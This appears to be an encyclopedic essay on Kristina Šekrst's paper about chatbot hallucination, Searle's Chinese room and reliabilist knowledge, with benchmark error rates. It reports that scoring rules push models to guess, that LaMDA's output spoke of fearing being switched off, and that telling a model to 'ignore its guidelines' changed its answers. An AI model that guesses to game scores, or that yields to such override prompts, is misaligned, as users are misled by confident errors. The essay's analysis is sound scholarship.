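# Kristina Šekrst's "Chinese Chat Room": AI hallucination, understanding and knowledge

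## The paper and what it means by hallucination

Chatbots such as ChatGPT sometimes present false statements as fact. They may give the wrong date for a painting or cite an article that nobody wrote. Researchers call such output hallucination. It interests philosophers as well as engineers because it bears on whether the system behind a chatbot understands or knows anything, the question Kristina Šekrst takes up in *Chinese Chat Room* (2024). The title alludes to the Chinese room, John Searle's 1980 thought experiment about a system that handles Chinese symbols correctly without understanding them. Šekrst thinks that some concepts from epistemology, the theory of knowledge, can apply to chatbots by analogy, provided that their errors are rare enough.

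Hallucinations affect published research. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and found a sharp rise in citations of works that do not exist.

Šekrst teaches at the University of Zagreb. PhilPeople, a directory of academic philosophers, lists her doctorate in philosophy, with logic as its field, and more than ten years of research and engineering in machine learning. *Chinese Chat Room* appeared on 31 December 2024 in *Studies in Logic, Grammar and Rhetoric* 69 (82), pages 365 to 381. The journal is open-access and published by the University of Białystok. According to the preprint, the paper belongs to a special issue on the philosophy of artificial intelligence. It is one of several pieces on the same theme that led up to Šekrst's book, *The Illusion Engine*. In a January 2026 post introducing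 the book, Šekrst describes the paper as a re-examination of Searle's argument in a new empirical setting.

### How a fluent sentence can be false

A chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), a neural network that learns from text to predict the next piece of text. The software first splits the user's words into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Words with similar meanings get vectors that are close together. The vectors then pass through the layers of a transformer, the network design that LLMs use, and each layer adjusts each vector based on the vectors around it. The model then outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less probable tokens.

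Suppose the text so far reads "Leonardo painted the Mona Lisa in". Any year would complete the sentence grammatically. If 1503 often follows similar phrases in the training text, the program will probably rank it highest, but it will also give 1815 some probability, and it never looks the date up. If it picks 1815, the next sentence will continue from that date in the same assured tone.

To explain why training does not remove such mistakes, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points to the first stage of training, in which the network learns from vast amounts of text that is not labelled true or false. Spelling and matching brackets follow regular patterns, so large models rarely get them wrong, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern. When OpenAI's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the birthday of one of them, Adam Kalai, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

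### What counts as a hallucination

Šekrst defines hallucinations as unintended responses that contain false or misleading information presented as fact. Her first examples are the claims that Zagreb is the capital of France and that the Mona Lisa dates from the nineteenth century. She then follows a survey by Ji and colleagues in dividing hallucinations by how the output relates to a source text. An *intrinsic* hallucination contradicts the source, as when the source dates the Mona Lisa to 1503 and the system gives 1815. An *extrinsic* hallucination is a statement that the source can neither confirm nor refute, such as the claim that Leonardo really liked long walks.

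The statement in the second example may be true, but it still counts as an extrinsic hallucination because it lacks support. Dziri and colleagues, whom Šekrst also cites, likewise count any response as a hallucination if the supplied material cannot fully confirm it, even when it is correct. Šekrst gives another example in *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?*, a companion paper published in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2025. A summary reports that China has begun clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, though the article it summarises may not mention the trials. The report could be accurate, but a reader who has only the article cannot tell.

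So the word covers two faults, untruth and lack of support, but the opening definition mentions only the first. An output can also be true but unsupported. Suppose a museum leaflet misprints the date of the Mona Lisa as 1815, and a chatbot's summary of the leaflet gives 1503. The summary is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts its source, even though it is right about the painting.

Šekrst uses a second pair of terms, taken from OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4. *Open-domain* hallucinations are false claims about the world, whereas *closed-domain* hallucinations stray from a text or context that the model has to work with. The leaflet summary is a closed-domain hallucination only. If a user asks for the date without supplying the leaflet and gets 1815, the hallucination is open-domain. *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (2025), a research survey, divides hallucinations into three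 kinds: output may diverge from the user's input, contradict what the model generated earlier, or conflict with established knowledge of the world. The first two together make up the closed-domain kind, and the third is the open-domain kind.

In an endnote, Šekrst limits "hallucinations" to open-domain fabrications, excluding simple errors and mistakes in other contexts. This suits a paper about knowledge, since knowledge requires being right about the world. But it fits poorly with the intrinsic and extrinsic types, which both need a source to compare the output with, because in the open-domain case the user has supplied none. The companion paper partly solves this by treating the training data as the source for intrinsic hallucinations. That is hard to apply in practice, because the data include a large part of the internet and few people could check whether a remark about Leonardo's walks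 has any basis there. So falsity has to be the main test for open-domain hallucinations, and true but unsupported statements become marginal to the discussion. The difference between false and unsupported statements also matters for the error rates Šekrst cites, which mean little unless the reader knows which fault they count.

Šekrst also counts some chatbots' claims about themselves as hallucinations. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love to a journalist, Kevin Roose, and a Google engineer had earlier reported that a model was talking about its own self-awareness. Calling these claims false assumes that the systems have no such feelings or awareness. That is a reasonable assumption about the chatbots of 2023, but it is an assumption about minds, and it cannot be checked in an encyclopedia as the date of a painting can.

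### Where the errors come from, and how retrieval helps

Šekrst names two sources of hallucination, one of which is the training data. Datasets are too large for anyone to check line by line, so human errors get in, and they may contain little about specialised subjects. Another, subtler problem with the data is what the technical literature calls source-reference divergence. To teach a network to summarise, for instance, engineers may collect articles and pair them automatically with existing summaries. If some of those summaries contain details that the articles lack, the network learns to add unsupported details.

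The other source is training and text generation. The encoder, which turns text into vectors, may learn wrong correlations between parts of the data. The decoder, which turns vectors back into text, may draw on the wrong part of the encoded input, or its design may make errors likely. A higher temperature setting during generation produces more varied text and, Šekrst says, more hallucinations. *Unjustified untrue "beliefs"*, Šekrst's companion paper on logic, gives the same two sources.

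Later work gives some reason to doubt that better engineering could remove both, although they sound like fixable defects. OpenAI gives the analogy of an algorithm that has to label pet photographs with each pet's birthday. Even if every training label were correct and the algorithm were excellent, it would still make mistakes, because a photograph of a cat doesn't show when the cat was born. Šekrst's remark about sparse data covers part of this, but she presents sparseness as a shortcoming of datasets, while OpenAI's point is that some facts are arbitrary and cannot be worked out from others.

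OpenAI adds a cause missing from Šekrst's list. Most tests of LLMs award points for right answers and nothing for "I don't know". Guessing someone's birthday gives a model a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point that it could not get by admitting ignorance, so developers who want high scores end up with models that guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the research paper behind OpenAI's post, therefore recommends changing how existing tests award points rather than adding more tests for hallucination.

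In *Language Without Propositions*, Mácha (2026) proposes a deeper cause of hallucination. A proposition is the claim a sentence makes, which can be true or false. Mácha argues that current models don't internally represent propositions as true or false, so truth cannot constrain what they generate in the way factual talk requires. If this is right, cleaner data would treat only the symptoms. It would also be harder to credit LLMs with beliefs, since believing something ordinarily means taking a proposition to be true.

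Šekrst wrote in 2026 that there are patterns and partial answers but still no comprehensive theory of why models hallucinate, whereas OpenAI maintains that the statistical mechanisms are understood. These positions are closer than they sound, because a statistical account can predict that rare, arbitrary facts will cause the most trouble without explaining why a given model wrote 1815 on a particular occasion.

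The remedy Šekrst discusses most is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means fetching outside documents and adding them to the prompt. Suppose a user asks for the date of the Mona Lisa. A separate program first searches an online encyclopedia, finds a passage that gives 1503, and pastes it into the prompt beside the question. Because the prompt now contains the answer, the LLM is far more likely to generate "1503". Šekrst also applies the term to systems in which the model answers first and a web search then checks the result.

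Retrieval in effect turns an open-domain question into a closed-domain task. It can fail if the search returns a poor source or if the model strays from a good one. *New sources of inaccuracy*, an article in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, identifies RAG with the "search the web" function in many chatbots. According to the article, RAG improves accuracy, but hallucinations persist because the model still predicts the next likely word.

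### The argument in outline

The rest of Šekrst's paper depends on an old definition of knowledge as justified true belief. On this definition, a person knows that Leonardo painted the Mona Lisa in 1503 if it is true, the person believes it, and the person has good grounds for believing it. A lucky guess isn't knowledge because it lacks grounds. Edmund Gettier published counterexamples to the definition in 1963, in which someone has a justified belief that is true only by luck. Šekrst sets these aside because chatbots raise an earlier problem, which is whether they believe anything at all. Their output can certainly be true, and something might serve as grounds for it.

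Her argument then goes as follows.

1. The words that people use about chatbots presuppose minds. They say that ChatGPT "believes" something or "tells lies", and the term "hallucination", which comes from human psychology, already suggests perception and thought.
2. Searle's problem still applies. A system can behave as if it understood language without understanding it. Šekrst does not rule out that machines might one day understand or be conscious; she objects to discussing the matter in concepts made for humans.
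3. Knowledge as justified true belief requires beliefs, and beliefs are mental states. She is not ready to ascribe those to LLMs.
4. Reliabilism might still fit by analogy. This is the view that a belief is justified if the process that produced it yields mostly true beliefs, and it asks only for a fairly good process, never an infallible one.
5. It fits only where engineers keep hallucinations down, by retrieval and other means. Without such measures, Šekrst finds it difficult to speak of a reliable process at all.
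6. Human and machine errors run parallel, since people are fallible too and much of what goes on in their brains is as hidden as the workings of a neural network. But humans and LLMs have different ontologies, by which she means that they and their states are different kinds of thing.

The argument depends most on its fourth step, which achieves less than one might hope. Reliabilism is a theory of what makes a belief *justified*, not of how to get a belief. The obstacle in the third step therefore remains, and the conclusion depends on how far reliabilism can be applied "by analogy". Šekrst's wording also shifts. At one stage she writes that, with hallucinations under control, "we are definitely talking about a reliable process of producing knowledge", but by the last page the philosophically careful word for what such a system produces is "information".

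No philosopher appears to have published a reply devoted to *Chinese Chat Room*, so the objections discussed below come from work on the same questions. Šekrst mentions in an endnote that two papers on similar issues came out after she had submitted hers: "Can AI believe?" by Piedrahita and Carter, and "Does ChatGPT have a mind?" by Goldstein and Levinstein. Other work focuses on the people who use these systems. In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, for example, Hila (2025) examines how justification is spread across groups of people and what may threaten it when they come to rely on LLMs.

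## Whether a chatbot understands: the argument from Searle's room

Much of what Šekrst says about chatbots depends on the distinction between behaving as if one understands a language and actually understanding it. The American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) gave the best-known defence of this distinction in 1980.

### The man in the room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, challenged claims about programs that Roger Schank's group at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. Given a story in which a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt to a crisp and storms out without paying, Schank's program could correctly answer whether he ate it. The story doesn't include the answer, but the program could draw on stored information about restaurants. Some researchers held that such a machine literally understood the story, and that its program explained how people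 understand stories. Searle called this position strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program really is a mind. He had no objection to weak AI, the view that computers are only useful tools for studying the mind.

To test the strong claim, Searle imagined doing the computer's work himself. He is locked in a room and knows no Chinese, so the characters look to him like meaningless squiggles. People outside pass him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with English rules for matching its symbols to those of the first by shape alone. A third batch comes with more rules, for which symbols to hand back when he sees certain others. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the rules a program and treat the symbols he returns as answers. The rules are so good that nobody could tell his answers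 from a native speaker's.

The same people also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. To someone outside the room, his English and Chinese answers look equally good, but he understands only the English ones. A computer running the program would have nothing that he lacks, since it too would match shapes by rule. Searle concludes that running the program cannot be enough for anyone or anything to understand Chinese.

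*The Chinese Room Argument*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reduces the argument to two premises. The first is that if strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it comes to understand Chinese. The second is that Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese. The conclusion is that strong AI is false. In *Is the brain's mind a computer program?*, Searle (1990) stated the underlying principle in terms of syntax (the formal handling of symbols) and semantics (what the symbols mean). He argued that programs have only syntax, minds have semantics, and syntax alone doesn't supply semantics.

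Searle concluded only that a program by itself could not make a machine think. He thought it obvious that machines could think, since human brains are machines that do. He also allowed that people might one day build an artificial thinker by reproducing the brain's causal powers.

### What Šekrst takes from it

*Chinese Chat Room* contains no new version of Searle's room, despite its title. Šekrst summarises the original in a paragraph and doesn't discuss the standard replies. Her summary leaves out the person in the room and describes a computer that learns to give the right output for a Chinese symbol "without actually understanding what is going on". But whether the computer understands is what is in dispute. Searle put a person in the computer's place because a person can tell us that he doesn't understand the Chinese. By leaving him out, Šekrst states Searle's conclusion without giving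 a reason to believe it.

Šekrst also defines strong AI differently, as a system that "actually possesses something like a mind and consciousness" rather than Searle's thesis about programs. The difference matters when she considers whether LLMs might provide better evidence for strong AI as they grow more complex. She accepts that they might, because she leaves open whether machines could ever understand or be conscious. Searle could not have agreed so easily, because if his argument works, a complex program is no closer to understanding than a simple one. Šekrst draws a weaker conclusion from the room, one that many of Searle's critics could accept, that convincing behaviour doesn't prove understanding.

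### The systems reply and the robot reply

Some of those critics agree that the man understands no Chinese, but argue that he is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and that the whole system may understand. Searle replied by supposing that the man memorises everything. The man can then leave the room and do all the calculations in his head, so the whole system is inside him, but he still doesn't know which Chinese word means "hamburger". Searle added that if the right input, output and program were enough for understanding, we might have to say that the stomach understands, since at some level of description it also processes information.

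The example of the memorising man may not settle whether anything understands Chinese. The philosopher David Cole, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, argues that if people outside ask in Chinese how tall the man is or what he had for breakfast, the answers will express the memories and opinions the program supplies, not Searle's own. If anyone understands Chinese here, it is a second mind that the running program creates, and Searle's ignorance of Chinese is not evidence about that mind. This "virtual mind" reply exposes a gap in Searle's argument, although it doesn't show that a second mind exists. Searle would say that its defenders' only reason for positing one is that the answers are good.

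Other critics accept that a computer shut in a room can't know what a hamburger is, but argue that if it controlled a robot with a camera and moving arms, its symbols could acquire meaning from the things the robot detects and handles. Searle replied that these critics had conceded that thinking is more than symbol manipulation. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he sends out move the arms, but he doesn't know this and only has more symbols to match. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected at the time that a man shuffling paper may be the wrong sort of link between a symbol and the world, and that some other link could still be the right sort. The exchange bears on the many chatbots that now accept photographs. For Searle, a photograph would reach the model as more uninterpreted symbols, while on Fodor's early view,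 whether the symbols had meaning would depend on what connects them with the things in the picture.

### Could the man run a neural network?

Mugleston, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemology in the Age of Large Language Models*, argue that Searle's argument does not apply to LLMs at all. In 1980 most AI programs followed explicit rules that programmers had written for handling symbols. An LLM has no such rulebook, because its network learns correlations between word vectors. They suggest that an LLM in the room would be like someone who had received many pairs of questions and answers and had gradually built up an internal dictionary. They acknowledge that Searle anticipated such objections. He held that a digital computer works on formal symbols, however advanced the technology.

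We can test the objection by asking whether the man could do the network's work by hand, and he could. A trained network is a long list of fixed numbers, called weights, and instructions for calculating with them. His rulebook would contain the weights and a table that turns each Chinese character into a row of numbers. He would look up the rows, do the calculations layer by layer to get a probability for every character that could come next, roll dice to choose one, and repeat the process for the next character. A model with a billion weights, which is small by current standards, needs roughly two billion multiplications and additions per token, so at one a second the first character would take him more than sixty years, but the argument doesn't depend on speed. He could even do the training by hand, because the procedure for adjusting the weights is also arithmetic, and he wouldn't need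 to know Chinese for any of this.

Searle made much the same point in 1990 about the neural networks of the time. He imagined a "Chinese gym" full of people who speak only English and carry out the operations of a network's nodes and connections. He noted that one man working alone could do any computation that they do together. So Mugleston and colleagues are right that nobody writes the rules of Chinese into an LLM, but the model still follows rules about numbers.

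The objection is stronger as a version of the systems reply. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland agreed with Searle about rule-based programs but thought that a network organised like a brain might be different. They pointed out that no neuron in a person's brain understands English, though the whole brain does. Copeland calls Searle's gym argument fallacious in *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, and has explained elsewhere that each person's failure to understand Chinese doesn't imply that the gym as a whole fails to understand it.

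Mugleston and colleagues offer some evidence of what such a whole might contain. They cite Toshniwal and colleagues, who trained a transformer only on written sequences of chess moves and found that it learned to track where the pieces stood. If the man computed that network by hand, he would be tracking a chess game without knowing it, so the calculation could represent the board despite his ignorance. Searle would answer that symbols have no meaning of their own, and that an onlooker could read the same ones as chess moves or as stock market predictions. That seems less convincing here, because the network's numbers vary with the position of the pieces and let it predict legal moves. A stock market reading would not explain why those predictions are right.

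Whether tracking something in this way counts as understanding it depends on what understanding requires. Searle later tied understanding to consciousness, and a representation of a chessboard is hardly evidence of consciousness. People who think understanding can exist without consciousness have no reason to accept his requirement. Šekrst can therefore say that Searle's problem still applies to LLMs, in the sense that their design doesn't exempt them. But the old dispute about whether the whole system understands also still applies, and she takes no position on it.

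### Reckoning, judgment and AI-complete problems

Šekrst also cites the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, whose 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes reckoning, the calculation at which AI systems excel, from judgment, the ideal to which we should hold full human intelligence. By Šekrst's account, Cantwell Smith thinks that AI systems lack the capacity for genuine understanding. He also notes that a neural network's "knowledge" may be spread across all its weights, which makes it hard to translate into another form. The distinction is a useful way to name what a system that calculates well might lack, but Šekrst doesn't give the reasons behind it. She also doesn't answer the objection that enough reckoning may add up to judgment.

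Šekrst proposes talking about AI-complete problems instead of asking whether a machine is conscious or could pass for human. She takes the idea from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2012), who modelled it on the theory of computation. In that theory, an efficient method for solving any one of certain problems would give an efficient method for all the others in its class. Yampolskiy imagines a "Human Oracle", a hypothetical machine that solves difficult problems instantly. A problem is AI-complete if the Oracle can solve it and an algorithm can convert any other AI problem into it in polynomial time. Polynomial time means, roughly, that the time needed doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the problem. His examples of AI-complete problems include understanding natural language, interpreting images, solving problems, and representing knowledge and reasoning with it.

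This has the advantage of covering more than conversation, which critics have long complained is all that the Turing test covers, since a machine passes it by seeming human in a written exchange. It also lets people discuss what a system can do without using mental terms. But it doesn't answer Searle's question. "Natural language understanding" names a task in computer science, and with a good enough rulebook the man in the room would perform that task while understanding nothing. Alan Turing similarly replaced the question of whether machines can think with his imitation game in 1950. Šekrst considers AI-completeness more precise than such games, and perhaps it is, but it still measures performance rather than understanding.

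Models in late 2026 converse fluently, interpret images, write software and prove new theorems, so they now do well at every kind of task on Yampolskiy's list. It is unclear whether they have solved any of the problems, because they still hallucinate and the definition doesn't specify how many errors a solution may contain. Even a perfect score would not settle the philosophical disagreement. Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, observes that people who believe LLMs have passed the test still disagree about whether passing makes the models intelligent.

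### Claims of love and sentience

If behaviour can mislead us into seeing a mind where there is none, we may also overlook a mind that is there. Šekrst takes up this possibility in *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?*, using two incidents. In June 2022, Google engineer Blake Lemoine released conversations with LaMDA, the company's dialogue model. Its output included statements that it was aware of its own existence and deeply afraid of being switched off, and Lemoine concluded that it was sentient. Google suspended him within days and dismissed him the following month. In the other incident, the Bing chatbot produced a declaration of love to Kevin Roose.

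Šekrst counts the declaration as a hallucination because Dziri and colleagues' definition includes feelings and opinions that the source material doesn't support. She finds LaMDA's claim to sentience harder to classify. If a conscious system truthfully reported its experience, we might be unable to tell the report from a fault in the data or the processing, and could dismiss real consciousness as an error. Her closing sentence reverses Searle's example, suggesting that people might miss a machine that understood because they would insist that it only acted as if it knew Chinese. For now, though, she thinks such statements are far more likely to be faulty output.

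Part of the difficulty comes from the definition of hallucination. A woman with a headache who says that her head hurts isn't hallucinating, even though no document confirms it. Reports of experience seldom have that kind of support, so its absence can't show that a chatbot's report is false. Showing that would require an independent way to detect consciousness. Šekrst cites the neuroscientist Giandomenico Iannetti, who says that no established measure exists for AI and that even in humans we can only infer consciousness from brain activity.

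Šekrst also ran a small test, prompted by the question of whether something like consciousness would still emerge in a model whose training data never mentioned it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, attributed this question to OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. As a rough stand-in for such a model, Šekrst used a version of BERT, an older language model that she describes as trained mainly on Wikipedia. When she asked it whether anyone had survived the Titanic, it gave a plain factual answer. She infers that a model with less subjective material in its training data avoids hallucinations but also loses anything that resembles conscious thought.

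The test can't support that inference. BERT does not generate text, as Šekrst notes. The version in her footnote answers a question by marking where the answer begins and ends in a passage the user supplies. It can mark the wrong words, but it cannot invent a survivor or declare its love, whatever its training data contained. BERT therefore differs from chatbots in design as well as training data, and the design alone could explain why they behave differently. BERT's training data also covered consciousness, since Wikipedia has articles on it.

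### Where a chatbot's statements about itself come from

In *Who Put the I in AI?* (September 2026), Šekrst provides a better test by tracing such statements through the training of two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo 2, whose developers have released versions saved at different stages. Developers first train a model on general text. They then train it on a much smaller set of example dialogues, which teach it to answer as an assistant, and on people's preferences between answers.

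Šekrst counted how often the phrase "as an AI language model" occurs in the text for each stage of training. It never appears in the 383 billion tokens of Pythia's training text. It appears 0.28 times per billion tokens in the text she used to represent OLMo 2's general training text, and about 2,664 times per billion in the example dialogues. She also measured how likely OLMo 2 was to complete "As an AI language model, I don't have" with "feelings". The probability stayed near zero through four trillion tokens of general text, then rose about 200-fold after training on the dialogues. This contradicted her prediction that the model would learn to deny having feelings from chatbot transcripts on the web.

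The finished model's answers depended heavily on the prompt. When Šekrst asked whether it was conscious, it said no in 23 of 25 trials. When she told it to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it said yes in 19 of 25. When she asked it to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human life in 24 of 25, with walks by a river and birdsong in the morning.

Šekrst concludes that neither a chatbot's denials of consciousness nor its affirmations are evidence about whether it is conscious. A report can serve as testimony only if its "I" refers to the system that produces it and the state it describes helps produce the report. The people who choose between answers during training have no access to any inner state of the model, so they would reward the same denial whether it was true or false.

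This position is firmer than the one in the 2025 paper. If nobody has shown that the Bing chatbot's declaration depended on any state resembling love, there is no need to call it a hallucination, which suggests that it must be false. The same standard applies to chatbots' current modest denials, which are no better as evidence than LaMDA's statements about fear.

The models in the study had at most 1.4 billion parameters, or adjustable weights, so much larger chatbots may behave differently. Šekrst also acknowledges that tracing a sentence to its training text doesn't prove that no inner state contributes to it. To test for such a contribution, she argues, researchers would have to identify an internal state by some means other than the model's reports, alter it while keeping the prompt the same, and see whether the report changes to match. She cites Lindsey (2025), who inserted representations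 of known concepts into models and found that their reports matched the inserted concepts about 20 percent of the time under favourable conditions. There is no reason to think those concepts are experiences, but researchers could in principle use a similar method to identify a report that depends on an inner state, which they couldn't do from the chatbot's words alone.

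## Whether a chatbot can know: reliabilism and measured error rates

Searle's argument concerns understanding. Whether a chatbot can know something might be easier to settle, because reliabilism ties knowledge partly to how often a process gets things right, which researchers can measure.

### What reliabilism asks for

The American philosopher Alvin Goldman gave the theory its best-known form. As Šekrst quotes him, a belief is justified if and only if it comes from a "reliable psychological process", one that produces a high proportion of true beliefs. Suppose Ana looks out of the window in daylight and comes to believe it is raining. Eyesight nearly always produces true beliefs about rain, so her belief is justified, even if she has no idea how her eyes work. If she had got the same belief from a horoscope, it would be unjustified, even if it were raining.

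This makes reliabilism a form of externalism. Internalists think that the justification for a belief depends entirely on the believer's own mental states, such as the reasons she could give for it. Externalists think that facts outside her awareness can matter too, including the track record of her eyesight. Šekrst doesn't take sides in this dispute. She chose reliabilism because it requires only fairly reliable processes, which makes it convenient for comparing people with machines. If justification required a process that could never fail, the possibility of Descartes's demon, which could deceive us about everything we seem to perceive, would leave us with hardly any justified beliefs. Reliabilists don't require that, so an occasional wrong date need not disqualify a chatbot. It is unclear how many wrong dates would, because the standard of "a high proportion" doesn't specify an exact threshold.

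### The missing beliefs

Goldman's definition covers only beliefs that come from psychological processes. Šekrst does not credit LLMs with mental states, so on her view the definition can't apply to them literally. Yet she says that once engineers have reduced hallucinations, text generation is "a generally reliable process of producing justification".

Šekrst's defence is that the words apply by analogy. In her paper on justification logic, she suggests that a model's predictions might correspond to beliefs, and its training data and training process to their justification.

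We can make the analogy more modest by dropping beliefs and calling a chatbot reliable if most of the statements it generates are true. That is sensible to measure, but a good thermometer is reliable in the same sense, and nobody thinks a thermometer has justified beliefs about the weather. So the modest analogy supports the word "information", which Šekrst prefers by the end of her paper, but not "knowledge".

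The other option is to argue that LLMs do have beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein come closest to this in "Does ChatGPT have a mind?", where they argue that LLMs have robust internal representations of the world by the standards of several philosophical theories of representation. But beliefs also guide action, and Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether LLMs have stable enough dispositions to act. If LLMs do, Goldman's theory could apply literally and Šekrst would not need the analogy, though error rates would matter either way.

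### The figures in the paper

Šekrst supports her claim of reliability with two sets of figures. On a leaderboard run by the software company Vectara, GPT-4 Turbo hallucinated in 2.5 percent of cases, while some other models did so in 10 to 20 percent. According to OpenAI figures she also cites, the first version of GPT-4 scored 19 percent higher than an earlier model at avoiding false claims about the world, and 29 percent higher at avoiding departures from a supplied text.

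According to Vectara, the leaderboard tests each model by giving it articles to summarise. A second model, built to detect hallucinations, scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The hallucination rate is the percentage of summaries counted as hallucinations, excluding articles the model declined to summarise.

Nobody checks whether the articles are true, so a summary that repeats an article's mistake should pass. But Šekrst restricts "hallucination" to false claims about the world, so her most impressive figure measures a kind of error she had excluded. She concedes that the figure is "just a sample metric" and doesn't match the real state of affairs, but she still relies on it.

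OpenAI's 19 percent figure does concern false claims about the world, but it measures improvement over an earlier model rather than GPT-4's error rate. If the earlier model had avoided false claims on 40 percent of the questions, a 19 percent improvement would bring GPT-4 to about 48 percent, and a 19-percentage-point improvement would bring it to 59 percent. Neither score would make it reliable. To show that GPT-4 was reliable, Šekrst would have needed its actual score.

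The summary test can still support part of her case. Some processes, such as reasoning, start from existing beliefs, and even good reasoning often leads to false conclusions if its premises are false. Goldman called such a process conditionally reliable if it yields mostly true beliefs when it starts from true ones. Faithful summarising similarly yields true statements if the article is true. The reliability of a chatbot that retrieves documents before it answers therefore depends on the documents as well as the model, and the leaderboard measures only how faithfully the model reports them. If 90 percent of the retrieved passages were true and the model reported 97.5 percent of them faithfully, about 88 percent of its answers would be both faithful and true.

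### Which process produced the answer?

Even the right kind of error rate has to be the rate of a particular type of process, which raises the generality problem. In an example Šekrst takes from Goldman and Bob Beddor, Smith sees a maple tree outside his house and believes that a maple tree is there. We could classify the process behind his belief as vision, as seeing a tree, or as seeing a maple tree outdoors. Each type has its own success rate. For example, people may be better at recognising trees than maples. Whether Smith's belief is justified could therefore depend on the type we choose, and any choice seems arbitrary.

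Šekrst thinks a proposal by the philosopher Jack Lyons could be useful for AI, though she doesn't claim to solve the problem. Lyons identifies types of psychological process with information-processing algorithms, together with the parameters that affect how well they work. For Smith, the type would be something like recognising objects by sight from a certain kind of stimulus, in certain lighting, with his attention distributed in a certain way. For an LLM, Šekrst suggests the type could be "talking about maples" with a given knowledge base and parameters. Her main example of a parameter is temperature.

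In the companion paper on consciousness, Šekrst tested the effect of temperature by asking several versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 who the last survivor of the Titanic was. At low temperatures, GPT-3.5 gave the right answer, Millvina Dean, who died in 2009. At higher temperatures, it sometimes named Violet Jessop or Eva Hart, who also survived the sinking but died earlier. Šekrst doesn't report the settings or how many times she asked, so the test doesn't provide an error rate, but it does illustrate how one setting can change the answers.

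This is because the program raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose that each name is a single token and that a model gives Dean a probability of 60 percent, Hart 30 percent and Jessop 10 percent.

| Name | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean | 78% | 60% | 47% |
| Hart | 20% | 30% | 33% |
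| Jessop | 2% | 10% | 19% |

Lowering the temperature helps here only because the right name was already the most probable. If the model had given Hart 60 percent and Dean 30, lowering the temperature to 0.5 would have raised the chance of the wrong answer, Hart, to 78 percent. So a low temperature makes answers more consistent, but more accurate only on subjects where the model's most probable answer tends to be right.

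The example also shows how hard it is to treat a model's statements as its beliefs. If a person named three different last survivors in one afternoon, we would doubt that they believed any of their answers. The model's probabilities might be better candidates for beliefs, since people can also be 60 percent confident of something. But Mácha's objection would apply, because the probability that "Dean" comes next need not be a degree of confidence that Dean was the last survivor.

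The parallel with Lyons has one clear strength as an answer to the generality problem, which is that engineers can look up a model's temperature, whereas nobody can measure exactly how Smith distributed his attention. But "talking about maples" is a topic, and the same algorithm runs whether the user asks about maples or a stranger's birthday. If we ignore the topic, every answer from a model at a given temperature has the same justification, so its statement that Paris is the capital of France is no better justified than its guess at the birthday. If we include the topic, we again have to choose arbitrarily between maples, trees and plants. Including the exact prompt would make the process too specific. At a temperature of zero the program always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should always get the same answer. The process would then be right every time or wrong every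 time, and calling an answer reliable would mean only that it was true.

### What later tests found

"Summarising an article" is too broad a type to have one useful error rate, even for a single model. In November 2025 Vectara replaced its set of 1,000 articles with more than 7,700, some of them much longer and about half of them difficult, such as a page from an electronics manual. On the new set, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3 percent. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4 all exceeded 10 percent, and the newly released Gemini 3 Pro reached 13.6 percent. Rates were generally higher for longer articles and consistently higher for difficult ones.

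*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that is a better source on false claims about the world. It tests whether models can recall facts in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and whether they decline to answer when they don't know. A model gains a point for a right answer, loses one for a wrong answer and gets nothing for declining, so it can't improve its score by making wild guesses. Artificial Analysis (2025), the testing company behind the benchmark, published the first results in November 2025. The best models scored only slightly above zero, which means they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones.

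Models have improved a great deal since then. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a version from October 2026 with the easiest questions removed, lists Claude Fable 5.1 as answering 68 percent of questions correctly, with a net score of 46. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so it answered 22 percent wrongly. It declined or partially answered the remaining 10 percent. About 76 percent of its definite answers (68 of every 90) were therefore right. A reliabilist needs this last figure, because Goldman's definition concerns the beliefs a process produces, not the questions it leaves unanswered.

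Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a higher net score, 54, and a "hallucination rate" of 11 percent, which this benchmark defines as wrong answers as a share of the questions the model didn't get right. If *c* is the percentage right and *w* the percentage wrong, then *c* − *w* = 54 and *w* = 0.11 × (100 − *c*). Solving these gives about 59 percent right and 5 percent wrong, so about 93 percent of Gemini's definite answers were true. It answered fewer questions correctly than Claude, but a user had much better reason to trust the answers it gave.

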